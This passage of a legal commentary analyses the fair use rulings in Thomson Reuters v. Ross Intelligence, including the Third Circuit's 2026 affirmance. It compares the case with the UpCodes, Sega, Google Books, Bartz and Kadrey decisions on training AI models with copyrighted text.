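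She confuses the copied text with the service. The Second Circuit asked whether the text that Google displayed could take the place of a book. Ross displayed no text from the headnotes, so Bibas applied that test correctly. Competition between Ross's service and Westlaw belongs under the fourth factor. His findings on the first and third factors are also consistent, because a company can copy for the same purpose as the owner without passing the owner's words on to anyone. But Sag's complaint is fair, because Bibas should have explained this.

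### The two markets

In 2023, Bibas left the question of market harm to the jury. He thought Ross might have created a new kind of platform that did not replace Westlaw, and the parties disputed whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes as training data. In 2025, he held that Ross had failed to disprove harm to either the existing market for legal research platforms or a potential market for data to train legal AI.

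The evidence that Ross and Westlaw competed as research platforms was clear. Thomson Reuters reproduced an advertisement that read "ROSS or Westlaw?" Ross replied that this was the wrong market, because it had copied headnotes and nobody buys headnotes on their own. Thomson Reuters answered that customers get headnotes through Westlaw subscriptions, just as they once got songs by buying CDs. Aistars and colleagues added that, by Ross's reasoning, someone who copied a few scenes from a film could claim that those scenes had no market. Thomson Reuters also noted that Ross was inconsistent, because it measured its copying against the whole of Westlaw to make the amount look small, but treated the headnotes as the whole work when the question was market harm.

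Ross's objection about the cause of any lost sales is harder to answer. Connectix could also take customers from Sony, and Canby called that legitimate competition. In 2023 Bibas wrote that he must consider the "source of the loss", because copyright generally protects owners only from losses caused by someone taking their expression. He did not return to this in 2025. No firm left Westlaw to read the same headnotes on Ross, and the advertisement promoted monthly contracts and questions in plain language. Thomson Reuters argued that a platform built on infringing copies harms the original whether or not customers see the copies. That makes sense if the headnotes made Ross's product better or cheaper, which seems likely. But Bibas did not examine how much of the competition resulted from the headnotes.

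The potential market for training data is more doubtful. Ross pointed out that Thomson Reuters had a policy against selling its content to competitors for any purpose, including AI training. Davies also told the appeals judges that counting this market was circular. A company owes a license fee only if its use is not fair, so a court that counts the unpaid fee as market harm has already assumed that the use is unfair. By this reasoning, every fair use would cause harm, because the owner could always say that it would have charged for the use.

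Thomson Reuters responded that courts avoid circular reasoning by counting only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. It argued that this market qualified because Ross had paid LegalEase for the memos, other legal research companies used AI, and Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on headnotes. It added that copyright owners may wait before entering a market. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents creative industries, told the court that uses like Ross's were "freely negotiable and licensable". That claim is hard to reconcile with Thomson Reuters' refusal to grant Ross a license. Ross's payment to LegalEase shows that training data had a price, but it also covered the weaker answers, which LegalEase had to find and grade itself.

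Considering only likely markets reduces the circularity but does not remove it, because companies are more likely to buy training licenses if they believe the law requires them. Bibas did not discuss this problem. He wrote that an effect on a potential market was enough and that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own tools. He could probably have reached the same result by considering only the market for legal research platforms.

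Bibas also changed his mind about the public interest. In 2023 he found it plausible both that Ross might make legal research cheaper and that copying like Ross's might discourage companies from writing headnotes. In 2025 he reasoned that the public can already read the opinions and has no right to Thomson Reuters' analysis of them, and that Ross could have created everything it took. Ross's ability to do so counted against it under both the first and fourth factors.

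### Why two factors outweighed the other two

Ross won the second factor because writing a headnote takes less creativity than writing a novel, so each side had two factors. Bibas gave the second factor less weight than the others. He gave the most weight to the fourth, market effect, following *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that called it the most important element of fair use. Ross objected that he had given too little weight to how close headnotes are to the law itself. At the Third Circuit argument, Ross's lawyer, Davies, said Ross should win even if it lost the first and fourth factors. Cendali, for Thomson Reuters, said she knew of no case with that result.

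Ross won the third factor but lost on its reason for copying and the effect on the market. Accolade had won *Sega* despite losing the third factor.

Bibas allowed Ross to appeal before any trial on the remaining headnotes and acknowledged that the questions "are hard under existing precedent".

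## The Third Circuit's ruling and the cases on generative AI

### Judge Bove's two comparisons

Third Circuit Judges Felipe Restrepo, Tamika Montgomery-Reeves and Emil Bove heard Ross's appeal in Philadelphia on June 11, 2026. Bove asked both sides about the software precedents. He first presented Thomson Reuters with the strongest argument for treating headnotes like the code in *Google v. Oracle*, then challenged Ross on *Sega* and *Connectix* during its rebuttal.

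Bove reminded Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, that people cannot read object code, and Davies agreed. "And Ross employees could read the opinions," Bove said. Davies answered that the opinions were not the copyrighted work, which is true but does not address Bove's objection. Accolade did not want Sega's programs for their own sake either, but it had no other way to reach the functions in them. Ross needed examples of legal questions matched with passages that answer them, and its staff could have made those by reading opinions. When Davies turned to *Google v. Oracle*, Bove called it "a different line of authorities" and said that Ross's intermediate step did not seem to him like the steps in the two Ninth Circuit cases.

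Bove's earlier question to Thomson Reuters was more helpful to Ross. Declaring code directs a programmer's command to the code that carries it out. Bove suggested that a headnote does something similar, because clicking on it sends the user to a part of the opinion "that is public and is everybody's". Dale Cendali, for Thomson Reuters, disagreed, saying that the Supreme Court had considered declaring code about as functional as code can be, and had mainly wanted to let programmers use familiar commands on a new platform. She added that Oracle had not entered the market for Java on mobile devices and did not seem likely to, while Ross directly entered Westlaw's market.

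The comparison between headnotes and the commands Google copied accurately describes what headnotes do for Westlaw's customers. Ross's case may even be stronger than the comparison suggests, since a headnote leads to a text that anyone may copy, whereas Google had to write its own code for the commands to call up. But Ross used the headnotes only as training examples, not to direct its customers anywhere, so the comparison helps Ross more on the second fair use factor, the nature of the copied work, than on its reason for copying.

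Bove also asked Davies several times how using Ross would have differed from logging into Westlaw. Davies eventually said that for someone who wants to find a case, "at some level, they're the same", though he insisted that the underlying technology was very different. Cendali called the training "just a means to an end". Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the argument on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

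### UpCodes, the precedent Ross hoped would win the appeal

Davies had opened with a newer case, the Third Circuit's April 7, 2026 ruling in a dispute between the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), which writes technical standards, and UpCodes, which posts building codes online. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), the question was whether a for-profit company may post free, word-for-word copies of private standards that governments have incorporated into law. The court refused to order UpCodes to take the copies down during the lawsuit because the company's fair use defense would probably succeed.

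According to *When standards become law, fair use kicks in*, by the law firm Reed Smith, three of the fair use factors favored UpCodes and the fourth was equivocal. Bloomberg Law's *Third Circuit Lets Site Keep Building Codes Online During Suit* (2026) reported that the court thought the effect on ASTM's market was probably limited and gave weight to the public benefit of access to the law. *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (Robertson, 2026) reported that AI companies welcomed the precedent but might find it hard to apply to their own cases.

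Davies told the judges that UpCodes required them to reverse Bibas. He argued that if posting a standard unchanged could be transformative, then turning headnotes into training data for a new kind of search had to be transformative too. He also read the decision as requiring Thomson Reuters to produce "concrete numbers" on lost business. Cendali cited the same decision for the rule that the copier must prove a lack of market harm. Thomson Reuters argued more broadly that UpCodes gave people access to the law, while Ross sold a substitute for Westlaw.

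Thomson Reuters had the stronger argument here. Once a government adopts a standard, people have to obey its exact words, so UpCodes could not tell them what the law requires by writing its own standard. But nobody has to obey a headnote, and Ross could have written different questions. The UpCodes case also counts against the view that hidden copies deserve special protection, since UpCodes showed the public everything it copied and was still likely to win because its reason for copying was strong.

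### The opinion of September 29, 2026

The panel affirmed Bibas's ruling. Ross had presented the appeal as a case about the future of legal AI, but Montgomery-Reeves wrote that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She observed that copyright disputes often involve new technology and that the court regularly applies established principles to it. In summarizing the fair use ruling, she wrote that Ross had aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters by using its materials "for a highly similar purpose".

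*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary by a writer on AI governance, goes through the panel's reasoning on each factor. On the first factor, the judges conceded that feeding headnotes to a program instead of showing them to lawyers "arguably" made a slight difference. They then considered the purpose of this step. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find law, and Ross used them to build a platform for the same purpose, so the judges found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

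The panel compared the two services as Bibas had, but it gave the hidden step some weight before deciding it was not enough. A company with a more distinctive product could still argue that the step is part of a new purpose.

Brinsa reports that the panel set aside both lines of precedent Ross relied on. It read the software cases, from *Sega* to *Google v. Oracle*, as excusing companies that had to copy to get at functions copyright does not protect or to make their programs compatible. Ross could have had its questions written from free court opinions, but headnotes were quicker to use. The judges responded, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." They also distinguished Google Books, which Bibas had not done, on grounds close to those Thomson Reuters had argued. Google's tool could lead people to buy the books, while Ross's was meant to replace Westlaw.

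That reading fits *Sega* and *Connectix* well but, like Bibas's, overstates how much Google needed Sun's declaring code. The Supreme Court excused Google's copying because it was more than convenient, though less than necessary, and Ross could not claim even that degree of need.

The panel and Bibas agreed on the second factor, which the panel found slightly favored Ross because headnotes are published and largely factual. They disagreed on the third factor, the amount taken. Bibas had found that it favored Ross because customers never saw the headnotes. According to Brinsa, the panel asked instead whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and found that it had, since the opinions were freely available and Ross's purpose was not transformative. Ross's figure of 0.08% did not help its case because the judges treated each headnote as a complete work.

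Under Bibas's approach, any company that kept its intermediate copies hidden could expect to win the third factor even if it lost the case, but the panel's approach also requires it to explain why it needed them. Ross could have used the opinions instead, and the panel therefore counted this against it under both the first and third factors, which involves some double counting. Still, the Second Circuit had also asked in Google Books whether the copying was necessary before it examined how much the public could see.

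According to Brinsa, the panel left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words verbatim can have a copyright, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did so. It discussed Ross's conduct in a footnote. Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee had asked about an account while posing as a lawyer in solo practice, and another had used a student account without disclosing who his employer was. The judges wrote that, to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use, it weighed against Ross. Davies, quoting the remark that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved", had told them good faith should not matter.

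### The market for something nobody buys separately

The fourth factor had troubled Bove at the Third Circuit argument. He told Cendali that the competition between the services seemed "a little disconnected from the use" of the headnotes. In 2023 Bibas had raised the same question, about what caused any losses, but he dropped it in 2025.

Cendali described three harms. Bibas had accepted the first two, the lost customers and the harm to a potential market for training data. For the third, she said that Ross had interfered with Thomson Reuters' exclusive use of headnotes to train its own tools. She said that this use began four years before Ross existed. Davies replied that Westlaw's early AI was a 2011 algorithm that led users from one headnote to another, not to opinions. If so, Ross was not simply repeating what Westlaw had already done.

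Montgomery-Reeves offered another way to connect the headnotes with the competition, citing *Video Pipeline*, an earlier Third Circuit decision about film trailers. Disney did not sell its trailers separately, but it used them to bring people to its website, so a company that showed them elsewhere could reduce their value to Disney. Headnotes might likewise be valuable because they attract subscribers to Westlaw. Davies answered that *Video Pipeline* involved reproducing trailers for the public, and that nobody could get a headnote from Ross. The distinction is a good one, because people who have watched a trailer on one site have less reason to watch it on another, but a lawyer who used Ross had not read any of Westlaw's headnotes through it.

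Cendali also asked the judges to consider what would happen if everyone did what Ross did. She asked why Thomson Reuters would keep hiring and training people to analyze the law if competitors could take the results. This argument depends less on how many customers Ross itself won. It also explains how hidden copying could do harm, since a rival that doesn't pay for editors can undercut a company that does. But Thomson Reuters would still have had Westlaw's subscription income, and it did not show how much of that income such copying would put at risk.

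Brinsa reports that the panel found the fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. That is a stronger basis than a market for training data, which has a circularity problem. But it means the ruling most helps copyright owners who compete directly with the company that trained on their work.

### Reactions and the attempt to reopen the case

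The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favors wide access to authors' work, criticized the ruling within days in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), whose full title adds that the court "Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. If the panel had applied this rule to the headnotes, Ross would not have needed a fair use defense.

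The merger doctrine resembles Ross's argument that there are only so many ways to state a holding accurately, and it has the same limit. The 2,243 headnotes are worded differently from the opinions, so there were at least two ways to make each point.

On the other side, the Copyright Alliance, which had supported Thomson Reuters on appeal, saw the ruling as a warning for chatbot makers. Madigan (2026) wrote for it on October 8 in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Companies that justify copying as efficient do have reason to worry, but the panel took care to limit its ruling, stressing that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. At the argument, Davies had said that Ross's technology was fundamentally the same as ChatGPT's and could have generated answers, and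 Montgomery-Reeves had replied, "But you don't." Law360 also reported that copyright lawyers expected the panel's reasoning to be tested in pending cases almost immediately.

Ross soon said it would seek Supreme Court review, as PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026) noted on October 4. First, on October 7, it asked the Third Circuit for three more weeks, until November 3, to request a rehearing en banc (by the full court instead of a panel of three). Thomson Reuters did not oppose the extension, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Ross then asked the full court to take the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

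### Bartz and Kadrey

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco, William Alsup in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and Vince Chhabria in *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that training a language model on books was transformative. Davies relied on this view, telling the Third Circuit that other district courts had called the technology "spectacularly" and "highly" transformational.

Cendali answered by reading from *Bartz*. In that ruling, Alsup agreed with Bibas that Ross's use was not transformative, because Ross had used a proprietary system for finding court opinions on a legal topic "to train a competing AI tool for finding court opinions". On this view, courts could rule differently on Ross and Anthropic even though both trained on copied text, because Anthropic's model could write new text on almost any subject, while Ross's tool did the same job as Westlaw.

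That reconciles the two results, but it again depends on how a judge describes the purpose. Alsup described Ross's tool by what it did for customers. A novelist could likewise say that a chatbot's developer used stories to train a machine that produces stories. That description would be less complete than Alsup's, because a general model also writes emails and software. It would fit much better if a company trained a model on romance novels in order to sell romance novels.

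Alsup and Chhabria disagreed more sharply about market harm. Alsup rejected the complaint that models would produce a mass of competing books, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought that these competing books could defeat fair use in many cases, even if none of them copied an old one, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of this harm. Cendali raised a similar concern in asking what would happen if everyone copied headnotes, since that harm would also go beyond the sales lost to one copier. Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic acquired its books, holding that using pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use, even though the training was.

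*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) identifies several ways in which Ross's case differs from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's tool was not generative, the legal summaries Ross copied showed relatively little creativity, and the tool competed more directly with the copyright owner. The differences in the type of tool and in competition help the makers of general models. The difference in creativity hurts them, because a company that trained on novels could not expect to win the second fair use factor as Ross did.

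### Whether a language model needs any particular text

The panel did not rule on a general language model, so how its necessity test would apply to one can only be inferred. The test might matter less for such a model. The panel connected Ross's lack of need with its lack of a transformative purpose, and under *Warhol* a copier needs a separate justification mainly when its purpose is close to the original's. A judge who agreed with Alsup and Chhabria about purpose might therefore ask for less proof of need.

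If a judge did apply the test, the answer would depend on whether the developer has to show a need for text in general or for the work of the author who sued. If text in general is enough, the test points toward fair use, because training looks much like *Sega*. Copyright does not protect grammar, facts or the common ways people explain things, but a model can learn these patterns only from examples of language, and a developer has to copy those examples to train on them. Ross could have had its contractors write 25,000 questions from public judicial opinions, but no developer could commission a replacement for most of the world's writing.

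Training looks much more like *Ross* when each work is considered separately. A developer could remove a single novel from a very large collection and probably get almost the same model, just as Ross could have used other headnotes. The developer could also look for books that are out of copyright or available under license. Google could not do the same with its book search, because leaving out a book meant that nobody could search it. This reading would weigh against fair use for nearly every author, since almost any one book is replaceable.

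The panel's treatment of each headnote as a complete work supports assessing need one work at a time. But Ross could have replaced all its headnotes at once, so the judges did not have to consider a collection that is irreplaceable as a whole even though each work in it can be replaced. If courts judge market harm by what would happen if everyone copied, as Cendali urged, developers can fairly ask them to judge need by what would happen if every author refused. The developers' argument would then depend on evidence of how good a model they could build from free and licensed text alone, which could differ for each kind of model.
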